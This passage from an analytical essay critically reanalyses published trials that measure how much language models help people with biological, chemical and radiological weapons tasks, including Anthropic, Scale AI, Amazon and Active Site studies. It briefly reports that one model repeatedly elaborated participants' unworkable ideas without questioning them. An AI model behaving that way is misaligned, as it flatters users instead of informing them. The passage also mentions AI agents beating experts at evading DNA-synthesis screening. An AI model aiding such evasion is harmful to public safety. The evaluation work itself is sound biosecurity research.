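The separate control groups mattered because participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days, twice as long as those in the Opus 4 trial, and the control group also did better with the extra time. Raw scores with a model rose by 0.17 between the two trials, while the implied control scores rose by nearly 0.07, so about two-fifths of the apparent improvement also occurred without a model. The ratio of model-assisted scores to control scores rose only slightly, from 1.82 with Opus 4 to 1.97 with Opus 4.5, and without margins of error it is impossible to tell whether the increase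 was more than chance.

Anthropic had registered two conditions in advance that it would treat as an important signal: a ratio above 2, or an average below 4.5 critical failures. Opus 4.5's ratio was just short of 2, and its average was more than one failure above 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the model did not need ASL-4 safeguards, but said this was less clear than it would have liked, partly because it had a limited understanding of how a state programme would use such help.

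### Why critical failures went up and then down

Anthropic's system cards report an average of 5.6 critical failures with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Taken literally, these figures mean that Opus 4.6 helped people less than Opus 4.5 did, and that Mythos Preview helped them more than either.

Chance could easily explain the difference of one failure between the Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 groups, which had ten participants each. Anthropic does not give the spread of individual results, but if the standard deviation were 2.5 failures, two groups of ten would have to differ by more than 2.3 failures for the difference to be statistically significant. On the same assumption, the drop of 2.3 failures from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which had 12 participants, would be borderline. Anthropic describes the Mythos Preview protocols as better on average than those written with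 Opus 4.6, and uses the word "significantly" only for the comparison with the control group.

Anthropic suggests that the different deadlines may also have played a part, since the Opus 4.5 groups had four days and the later groups three. This explanation is weaker than it first appears because everyone in these three AI groups had 16 hours for the task. The extra day gave people more time to rest or reflect between sessions, but no more working time.

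It's also possible that Opus 4.6 wasn't much better at virology than Opus 4.5. The two models scored almost the same on a multiple-choice test of virology troubleshooting, 0.483 and 0.477, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse on the automated virus-design tasks. Mythos Preview scored 0.574 on the multiple-choice test. Both the human trials and the multiple-choice test showed little change between the first two models and an improvement with the third.

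Anthropic published a chart of the control group's results but did not state the averages in the text, so the available figures are approximate. According to the wiki entry *claude mythos preview*, people with only the internet averaged 11.6 critical failures. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, puts their mean score at 0.27. If that score is right, Opus 4.6's score of 0.52 was about 1.9 times the control score, nearly the same as Opus 4.5's original ratio. The apparent decline between these models largely disappears when each is compared with people who had no model. The control group had only six members, so this ratio is very uncertain.

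The average protocol was better with Mythos Preview than with the older Opus 4.6, but the best protocol written with each model had two critical failures. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task five times on its own, with extra software tools. Those protocols averaged 4.0 failures, slightly fewer than the ones biologists wrote with the model's help, so the biologists may have been adding little by this point.

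### Fewer errors, but still no working protocol

No participant in these trials produced a complete protocol that avoided every critical failure. Counting only complete successes would therefore have given a score of zero for every model and shown no trend.

Such a count could miss a lot of progress, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that each of the 18 failures is equally likely and independent of the others. With an average of 8.4 failures, as with Opus 4, about one protocol in 80,000 would have none. With 4.3 failures, as with Mythos Preview, about one in 140 would. The real odds are probably better, because errors tend to cluster among weaker participants, which leaves the strongest with fewer. But when a task requires many steps to go right, the success rate can stay close to zero through several generations of models and then rise quickly. Flat success rates on such a task are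 therefore weak evidence against the not-yet view.

In February 2026, after consulting experts, Anthropic tightened its threshold from an average of 4.5 critical failures to 1.8, because it thought the new figure better reflected the obstacles people would meet in carrying out a protocol. Two months later Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the old threshold. Anthropic did not make the change to excuse this result, since it had published the new threshold before even an early version of Mythos Preview was available for general use inside the company. The calculation above also supports the change. An average of 4.5 failures would mean that about one protocol in 180 had none, while an average of 1.8 would mean about one in seven.

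Still, the company had called the original figure an important signal of increasing capability, and it was. A threshold can mark where a trend becomes worrying or where a protocol becomes usable. The February change gave up the warning about the trend to make the protocol usable.

Anthropic adds that even someone with a perfect-scoring protocol would still be far from carrying it out in the laboratory, because the procedure is difficult for experts too. Proponents of the physical-bottleneck view would agree.

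### What changed, and which models can be compared

The largest change was in the task. Novices in the planning trial had to cover the whole process of acquiring a weapon, while biologists in the protocol trial had to get one technical procedure right. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53 in the planning trial and 1.82 in the protocol trial. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the task, the participants, the grading or chance. Comparing Opus 4's planning ratio with Opus 4.5's protocol ratio therefore can't show that models became less helpful.

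Conditions also varied within each series. Deloitte updated the planning rubric after the first round. In the protocol trial, the deadline changed from two days to four and then to three, and the published scores for Opus 4.5 changed. Later participants also had newer tools, including web search and a research mode, so the cards measure Claude as a product more than the underlying model.

Anthropic says it measures uplift against the tools of 2023, when models were much weaker. But its control groups used the internet of 2025 and 2026, which had much more AI-written material and AI-assisted search. If that helped the control groups, the published ratios understate the gain over 2023 tools.

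Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 give the cleanest comparison because they share a task, a rubric, a deadline and a control group. The main flaw is that the Sonnet 4 tested was an early version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested in an earlier round, but Deloitte's updated rubric makes its planning ratio at least roughly comparable with those of the other two models.

In the protocol trial, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 can only be compared through their ratios because their deadlines differed. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had the same deadline and number of hours, so their critical failures can be compared directly, but they probably shared a control group. The April card shows one control group of six people for both models and gives the same Opus 4.6 average as in February. Anthropic seems to have reused the whole Opus 4.6 trial, including its control group, and recruited new people only for Mythos Preview.

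Reusing a control group saves money but weakens the comparison, because random assignment balances skill only among people in the same trial. If the biologists Anthropic recruited in the spring happened to be more skilled than those it recruited in the winter, the difference would look like an effect of Mythos Preview. Opus 4.5 had its own control group of 11 people, but its trial had a different deadline and different participants from the later ones. This makes the much-noticed rise from 5.6 to 6.6 one of the least reliable comparisons in the series.

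### Inventing something new

The virology protocol already exists in the scientific literature. Anthropic also ran a different set of studies to find out whether its models could help people devise new biological threats.

In the first trial, which Anthropic reported with Opus 4.6, 20 molecular biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on novel biological workflows. Some had a model and the others had only the internet. The AI groups scored about twice as high as the control group, with no statistically significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic had decided in advance that it would be concerned only if the difference from the control group was significant and some participants fully succeeded. No participant fully succeeded, and the graders did not broadly consider any plan highly creative or likely to work.

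For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked ten biologists with doctorates to construct a credible scenario for a biological catastrophe. All ten had access to the model and up to 16 hours to work. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but describes no control group, so the results can't be used to calculate how much the model helped. Outside experts graded the plans and found technical gaps in even the best. They considered the results consistent with those from earlier models. The model repeatedly elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas without questioning them.

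Two months later, in June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described another version of the exercise. Five teams took part, each with a biologist, someone with operational expertise and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but none produced a plan without critical gaps. In RAND's trial, however, users' own impressions of uplift had been unreliable. The results also can't be compared with those for Mythos Preview, because that exercise tested individuals rather than mixed teams.

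Anthropic no longer listed the virology protocol trial among its tests for Mythos 5. Only one of the model's human studies clearly had an internet-only control group. In that study, seven chemists with doctorates used the model to plan a novel chemical agent, and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift but gives no scores, and in a group of three, one unusually weak or strong chemist can change the average substantially.

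### When everyone has the model

The result that worried Anthropic most came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in language models to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three were specialists in plant disease, including two of the world's leading experts on the relevant subjects, and three were general microbiologists. Each team had 16 hours and access to Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

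Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be true, but with only six teams, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five even if all the teams had been equally good. Every team had the model, so the exercise does not show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The estimate of working days was the graders' judgement, not a measurement.

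Anthropic used this evidence to decide whether Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2, one of the thresholds that had by then replaced its ASL thresholds. A model crosses CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop and use a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, mainly because it rarely produced original ideas and its strategic judgment was poor, but said the decision was much less clear than for earlier models. The company restricted the model's advanced biology abilities to approved users.

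In September 2026, Anthropic repeated the crop exercise for Mythos 5.1 with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, though the graders could not reliably tell them apart from the generalists. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. The two exercises suggest that generalists with a strong model can come close to specialists with the same model. It is unknown whether this was already true of Opus 4, or would be true with no model at all.

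Anthropic also asked experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, indicating that the model saved them meaningful time. Two of the chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it 0. The biologists who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower. None of the human studies that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1 had an internet-only group. The company said it may skip demanding work such as uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. That makes sense for release decisions, but it leaves gaps in the data for tracking uplift across models.

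### The outside review of Mythos 5.1

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross the CB-2 threshold, but objected to how much the conclusion depended on the subjective judgement of a few people. They thought some of the human evaluations might have involved fewer than ten experts, and noted that only three had rated the model's help with chemical weapons. They urged Anthropic to enlist more experts.

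The reviewers were more troubled by the lack of independent checking. Anthropic had given outside organisations a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, such as its ability to act autonomously, but had disclosed no comparable assessment for chemical and biological weapons. At a minimum, the reviewers wanted an independent assessor to see the unpublished data, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They also suspected that one automated test, in which the model designs genetic sequences, had underestimated the model's ability. They estimated that the human experts it competed against had resources worth two to ten times as much as the model's.

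The reviewers wanted larger human evaluations, but they expected these to become impractical as models improve faster, so they also asked for new automated tests. Human trials already take so long that Anthropic runs them on early versions of its models. For Mythos 5.1, more experts would have made the ratings steadier, especially in chemistry, where the three experts disagreed sharply. But to measure uplift, Anthropic would also have needed to give some of the experts the same task without the model.

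## Two other text-based trials: Scale AI with SecureBio, and Amazon

Anthropic's trials had small groups and tested only the company's own models. Two larger text-based trials came out in 2026, and their main findings seem to contradict each other. In February, the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio reported that language models made novices about four times as accurate on biology tasks. In July, Amazon reported that its model gave people no material help in planning a biological attack.

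### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, so the researchers could compare each person's performance in the two conditions. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and knew Python. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to a group, and most did one long task.

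The AI group could use several models at once, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The control group searched the web with AI summaries switched off. The researchers logged all model use on their own platform but could not have seen someone open a chatbot elsewhere. Most of the people answering written questions had little to gain by cheating, though, because the researchers paid them by the hour with no bonus for right answers.

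Six of the eight task sets contained 206 questions in total, on subjects such as troubleshooting virology experiments and interpreting DNA sequences. The seventh had three coding tasks of up to five hours each. The last, Long-Form Virology, was one design problem in six parts that took up to 13 hours, including time to read a research paper.

### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also report that statistically adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. These figures look inconsistent, because 17% is only 3.4 times 5%.

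The figures are consistent because 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds compare right answers with wrong ones, so a person who gets 5% of questions right has odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying that by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or about 18% right. Rounding in the 5% figure can explain the remaining gap. The risk ratio is about 3.5, and the absolute difference is about 12 percentage points. With the control group held at 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to 12% to 27% accuracy with a model.

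Odds ratios and risk ratios are close when success is rare, but differ more as success becomes more common. On one set of questions about human pathogens, the control group scored 10.4% and the AI group 41.3%, which gives a risk ratio of 4.0 and an odds ratio of 6.1. For comparison with Anthropic's trial, whose results are ratios of scores, the right figure is therefore the risk ratio of 3.5, not the odds ratio of 4.16.

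The control group's low score also makes the ratio look large. On the Virology Capabilities Test, participants had to judge every statement in a list correctly to get credit. Someone flipping a coin for each statement would get a list of four right about 6% of the time, and longer lists less often. The control group scored 5.1%, so it may have done little better than guessing. The AI group also scored higher on a measure that gave partial credit, so strict marking doesn't fully explain the gain.

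### Results by task set

Average scores from Zhang and colleagues (a dash marks a figure that they did not state in the text):

| Task set | Internet only | With models | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best) |
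| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% (best) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 21.1% (best) |
| Coding: DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

The AI group scored higher on seven of the eight sets, including World Class Biology, which is not in the table. The largest absolute gain was 61 points, on a coding task about breaking up DNA sequences. The AI group also did significantly better on a coding task involving simulated laboratory robots.

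Four question sets had scores from experts who worked without AI, and novices with models beat them on three. The result is less impressive because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on most sets. Time alone does not explain it, since on the virology and pathogen tests, novices with only the internet had as much time as those with models and still scored far below the experts. But experts given 90 minutes might well have outscored the novices with models.

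The small number of people is another weakness. Ten people answered all the written questions, and some participants in the trial had previously worked on evaluating language models or writing prompts. The hundreds of answers are therefore much weaker evidence of how novices in general would perform than of how those ten did.

### Did newer models help more?

The trial used models of different ages, but its results can't show whether newer models gave larger uplift. Participants switched freely between models and often compared the models' answers, so the researchers could not attribute a correct answer to any single model. They report how often participants used each model (Gemini 2.5 Pro received a third of all messages) but not the gains from each.

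Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through the data collection, and the researchers added it to the platform. This was unplanned, but it was the closest thing to a test of whether uplift grows as models improve. They found no significant effect on the results. But only 11% of participants used the new model, and they already had several other strong models, so even a large improvement in one model might not have shown up.

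### The most hazardous tasks

Long-Form Virology is closer to a step in making a weapon than the question sets are. It was also the only test with no significant difference between the groups, and the control group scored slightly higher. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post drafted with AI help, argues that this was the trial's only real test of dangerous ability and that it produced the noisiest result.

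The post goes too far in calling the other tasks harmless, since troubleshooting work with viruses and human pathogens is clearly relevant to misuse. But the post is right about the noise. Only 15 people did the task, and the direction of the effect varied between parts. The AI group did better on the fourth part, the control group did better on the second, third and fifth, and they tied on the first.

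Zhang and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the lack of a gain. They gave both groups the research paper that the problem was based on, so nobody had to find it. When they ran models on the task without the paper, the models consistently found suitable literature. Much of a model's value may come from finding literature, and handing out the paper would have removed that advantage. The researchers also accidentally left a required instruction out of the version they gave participants, but it was missing for both groups, so this mainly affects comparisons with models working alone.

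Another task supports the critic. Both groups scored zero at getting past the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. This shows only that these novices could not do it with the models they had, not that models are useless for the task. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), AI agents have outperformed the median expert at this kind of work.

The post also questions Zhang and colleagues' finding that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting sensitive information. The figure is the share of those participants whose written comments a language model classified as containing no complaint about refusals. Many of the questions may never have triggered a refusal. On Long-Form Virology, two of the four models that the researchers tested on their own refused most or all of the prompts.

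### Why models alone often beat the people using them

On the molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, and novices who could consult several models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Many participants would have done better by submitting the best model's answers.

Part of the gap arises because the researchers picked the best model after seeing the scores, whereas participants had to guess which model to trust. On the pathogen questions, where the published comparison is with the average model, novices and models did equally well.

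Scale AI concluded that risk depends on how people use models as well as on what the models can do. About 81% of participants asked a model for a direct answer at some point, but 83% tried to verify what it told them, and about half were unsure which model to believe when answers differed. A novice who checks an answer and then overrules a model that knows more biology will usually make the answer worse. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

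Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, is the main exception. Novices with models scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems. But there were only 18 questions, so the gap is about one right answer. The researchers also stopped collecting data on this set early because a few participants had found questions from it online.

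The gap between how models perform alone and how people perform with them makes any trend in uplift harder to interpret. If people keep overruling a better model, it might raise benchmark scores a lot but human scores only a little. Uplift could also grow without a new model, as people learn when to defer to the current one. Anthropic's virology trial found a similar gap, with Claude Mythos Preview making slightly fewer critical errors alone than biologists made with its help.

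Deferring to a model has limits outside a test. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the control group. Models therefore improved people's judgement of their own answers but left them badly overconfident. Overconfidence would matter more in a laboratory, where acting on a wrong answer has worse consequences than losing a mark.

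### Amazon's 527 attack plans

Amazon asked people to write whole plans. It invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered and 527 took part, across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. (The published group sizes add up to 531.) Each participant played an attacker with a set target and budget. The budget was $7,500 in every domain except nuclear, where a smuggler had $75,000 to obtain and move material for a weapon.

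In each domain, Amazon divided participants into three groups of 35 to 49 people. The first group had six hours to write a plan using only the internet. The second had the same time and could also use the model, which Amazon gave a false name so that nobody would recognise it. Amazon calls the difference between these two groups' results generative uplift, meaning the gain in writing a plan from scratch. The third group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and spent four hours revising it with the model on the second. The improvement from the first version to the revised one is the revisionist uplift.

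Four to six experts graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. Technical experts scored the science at each stage, and specialists in terrorism, intelligence or law enforcement judged whether the attacker could carry out the plan without being caught.

The revision test has a flaw that makes the model look more helpful. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement on the second day could be due to four more hours of work. The ratings are consistent with this, since in three of the four domains the operational experts gave revised plans a better chance of reaching their target than plans written with the model in a single day.

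### A gain had to pass four tests

Amazon counted uplift as material only if at least one measure of plan quality improved enough both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. In each case, the improvement had to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and equal to at least 10% of the measure's range, which is one point on a scale from 0 to 10.

The size requirement keeps a trivial difference in a very large trial from being treated as a concern, but it also means that a gain of 0.9 points leads to the same conclusion as no gain. The 0.88-point gain among OpenAI's experts in 2024 would have failed this requirement, even without correction for multiple comparisons.

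Requiring both comparisons to succeed makes real effects easier to miss. If each had an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. The comparisons may also measure different abilities. In at least one domain, Amazon found statistically significant changes in opposite directions, so the model helped with one kind of work and harmed the other. Under this rule, a model that greatly helps people write plans but doesn't help them revise plans would count as giving no material uplift, even though an attacker needs only one of those kinds of help.

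Amazon's results by domain:

| Domain | Material uplift | AI-assisted plans rated expert-level | Average rated chance of delivery | Amazon's threshold for delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

Biology showed the least uplift of the four domains. In chemistry, the model did not improve the science, but the operational side of revised plans came close to the threshold. Only the radiological domain passed the threshold, mainly because the model improved the technical quality of new plans.

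The last three columns come from additional criteria and do not measure uplift, because they describe plans made with the model without comparing them with the control group's. The delivery thresholds are also hard to compare across domains. Amazon based them on how often past plots had reached delivery, so the threshold is lowest where real attackers have failed most often. Only 3 of 42 known radiological plots ended in the use of an agent, which gave a threshold of 7%. The chemical plans, at 11%, would have easily passed the radiological threshold, and the biological plans would have just reached it.

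After the radiological result, Amazon trained the model against the kinds of help it had given and updated its content filters. When Amazon repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This result reflects the new safeguards, so it should not count as a fall in uplift in a trend.

### Which model Amazon tested

Amazon describes the model only as a pre-release frontier model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026) appears to describe the same exercise. It reports that the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran a study with nearly 800 participants and found meaningful uplift only in the radiological domain. The higher participant count might include graders or people whose plans were unusable, but neither document explains the difference.

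If the model was Nova 2.0 Lite, it was probably weaker at virology than the best models in the Scale AI trial. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts score about 22%. Zhang and colleagues note that a leading reasoning model had already beaten 94% of expert virologists on that test. Their novices averaged 27.7% with help from several models, so a novice who copied Nova's answers would have done about as well.

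Like the models in RAND's trial, Nova seems to have had its safeguards on, since Krishna and colleagues credit existing safety systems for the results in the other three domains.

Amazon's earlier work also cannot show whether uplift grew between its models. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), three experts graded the model's answers to 120 biology questions. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. There was no control group, so these scores do not measure uplift.

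### Why both headlines can be true

The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Most of Zhang and colleagues' tasks were questions with a definite answer, so one good reply from a model could turn a wrong answer into a right one. A plan has many parts, and correcting one may barely change the overall grade. On Long-Form Virology, the task in the Scale AI trial most like a plan, models gave no measurable help, which matches the Amazon result.

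Zhang and colleagues also let people choose among leading models and compare their answers, while Amazon tested one model that was probably weaker in biology and may have refused some requests.

Amazon's decision rule would not hide an effect as large as Scale AI's. Scale AI's rise from 5% to 17% is 12 points on a 100-point scale, which would have met Amazon's 10% size requirement. The rule does hide smaller effects, so Amazon's "no" for biology is compatible with a model that made plans somewhat better.

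Differences between the participants are a less likely explanation. Amazon's biology group had taken at least one relevant college course, while most of the people who answered Scale AI's questions had studied other subjects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some training may gain more from a model than complete novices because they ask better questions. If so, Amazon should have found the larger effect.

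Neither trial is easy to place in a trend with Anthropic's. Amazon's biological planning task resembles the one in which Claude Opus 4 raised novices' scores from 25% to 63%, and Amazon's groups were about five times as large. But Anthropic's participants had two days and a model that would answer their questions. Because of these differences, the smaller effect Amazon published a year later is not evidence that uplift has shrunk.

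The Scale AI result fits both the not-yet view and the physical-bottleneck view, because participants didn't have to act on their answers. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares it with a trial by the research organisation Active Site, which used models from the same period and found no significant gain in completing laboratory work. The commentary argues that knowledge barriers are falling faster than physical ones. It also describes a case that neither trial covers, in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and then has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out.

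## Laboratory trials with novices

The not-yet view and the physical-bottleneck view predict different results from laboratory trials, but these trials are rare because they take months to set up. Two were pilots with ten or fewer participants. The nonprofit Active Site ran a third, with 153 participants, in the summer of 2025.

### Two pilots

Anthropic's eight-person pilot in 2024 found no evidence of uplift, but all the participants did so well on the basic protocols that the model had little room to help. Anthropic took the result as a hint that tacit knowledge might be a smaller barrier than many people had suggested. It then co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also helped fund Active Site's trial.

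For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers at Los Alamos recruited ten of the laboratory's employees who had never worked at a lab bench. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. Over three days, participants had to put a gene into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Anyone who failed could try once more.

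On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four people with o1 and three without it had finished, and a chemical test confirmed the protein in three and two of those cases, respectively. If o1 made no difference, a first-attempt lead at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in four. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which may have reduced the difference between the groups.

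The Los Alamos team acknowledged that the study was too small to produce statistically significant results, and argued that uplift studies should not focus on significance because participants differ too much. They preferred to watch how people use a model and where it misleads them. An earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but some users found its answers so long that they slowed the work down. Such observations help explain why a model is or isn't useful, but they can't show whether uplift has grown from one model to the next, because that requires comparable success rates.

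The team also recommended tasks that few or no people in the control group can complete. Active Site's main task was that hard, but few participants with access to a model completed it either.

### Eight weeks with no instructions

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the Active Site trial. They recruited people around Boston with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects, so they were new to lab work but not necessarily to biology. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025.

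The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used low-risk materials and did not form a single procedure. Participants began by learning to measure tiny volumes with a pipette. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a virus that does not cause disease. The last task was measuring the amount of RNA in a sample.

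For each task, participants received a goal but no protocol. Staff trained them only in laboratory safety. Participants had to choose the materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, without the safety classifiers that normally block hazardous requests and answers. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Firewalls blocked the control group from chatbots and AI search summaries. Four control participants later admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any conclusion. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

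### Nine people finished

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered one main outcome, completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) did so. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate.

Success rates in the Active Site trial, from Hong and colleagues and Active Site:

| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
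|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The interval for the main outcome ranges from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Completion rates were much lower than the researchers had expected, so the trial had far less statistical power than planned. Active Site acknowledges in its summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result.

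Cell culture is the best task for judging the models' effect, because enough people succeeded and enough failed to reveal a difference between the groups. The AI group's success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher (one-sided p = 0.059). This narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold even on a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.1. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

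Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider, at 80% to 63% (p = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, reasoning that each task involves a distinct skill. The Bonferroni correction that OpenAI applied in 2024 would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125, and this result would not have been significant.

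The AI group's lead in virus production comes partly from its lead in cell culture, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt to produce virus. Of those who succeeded at cell culture, about 26% of the AI group and 21% of the control group produced enough virus.

### The estimates made afterwards

Nine completions were too few for the main outcome to show much, so the researchers also fitted a statistical model to every participant's results on all five tasks. The model estimates a separate effect for each task but pulls the five estimates towards one another, assuming that the effect on one task is evidence about the effects on the others. It also allows for some participants being better than others at all the tasks.

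For the core tasks, this analysis gave a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35. A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the statistical model's assumptions hold. For a "typical" task of this kind, including ones that nobody attempted in the trial, the ratio was 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues estimated an 85.5% probability that AI models help at all on such a task.

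The raw ratio for the core tasks was below 1, but the pooled estimate is above 1 because it also uses results from tasks on which the AI group did better. By a rough calculation, about half of the information comes from pipetting and cell culture, the two tasks that most people completed. If models help with those two but not with cloning, an average over all five tasks doesn't accurately describe the effect on any of them.

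Researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the results may, even unintentionally, choose a flattering one. Hong and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing four versions of their statistical model and keeping the one that best predicted data it had not seen, whatever effect it gave. The other versions gave similar pooled estimates. The estimate of 1.42 is a reasonable best guess but weak evidence that AI models helped, since the interval includes both no effect and a moderate negative effect. The upper end of the interval is more useful. AI models from mid-2025 probably did not make novices more than 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical task.

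The researchers also split the four tasks other than pipetting into smaller steps, from starting work to finishing. The share of people who reached each step was larger in the AI group than in the control group for 21 of the 22 steps, all but the final step of cloning. Active Site's summary gives the figure as 16 of 17. For each task, the estimated probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%.

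The result of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it appears because the steps are not independent. Participants must pass the first three steps to reach the fourth, so a group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead. Some early steps also require little skill, such as reporting that one has begun or requesting materials, even the wrong ones. The halfway milestone that the researchers registered in advance for each task is a fairer check. The AI group was ahead on three of those four milestones and level on the other, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

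Models therefore seem to have helped people start and keep going. In a longer trial, that lead might have produced more completions, or the control group might have caught up.

### What the forecasters expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 77 people who predicted the results before they were known. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

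Superforecasters' predictions were the closest, with medians of 8% without a model and 16% with one. Virologists' were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%, apparently because they underestimated how hard their work is for a beginner. But virologists also expected the smallest proportional gain from a model. Their medians imply a ratio of 1.3, almost the same as the later pooled estimate, while the whole sample's medians imply 2.25.

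The trial shows that the forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but they may have been right about how much a model multiplies a novice's chances. The 95% interval for the absolute difference runs from 9.9 points worse with models to 6.9 points better, which excludes the 15-point gain that the median forecasts imply and narrowly excludes the superforecasters' 8 points. But the interval for the risk ratio includes 2.25.

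The result changed the forecasters' estimates of danger only slightly. In the first survey, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. In a second survey, after they had learned the result, the median was 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

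### Where the models' help ran out

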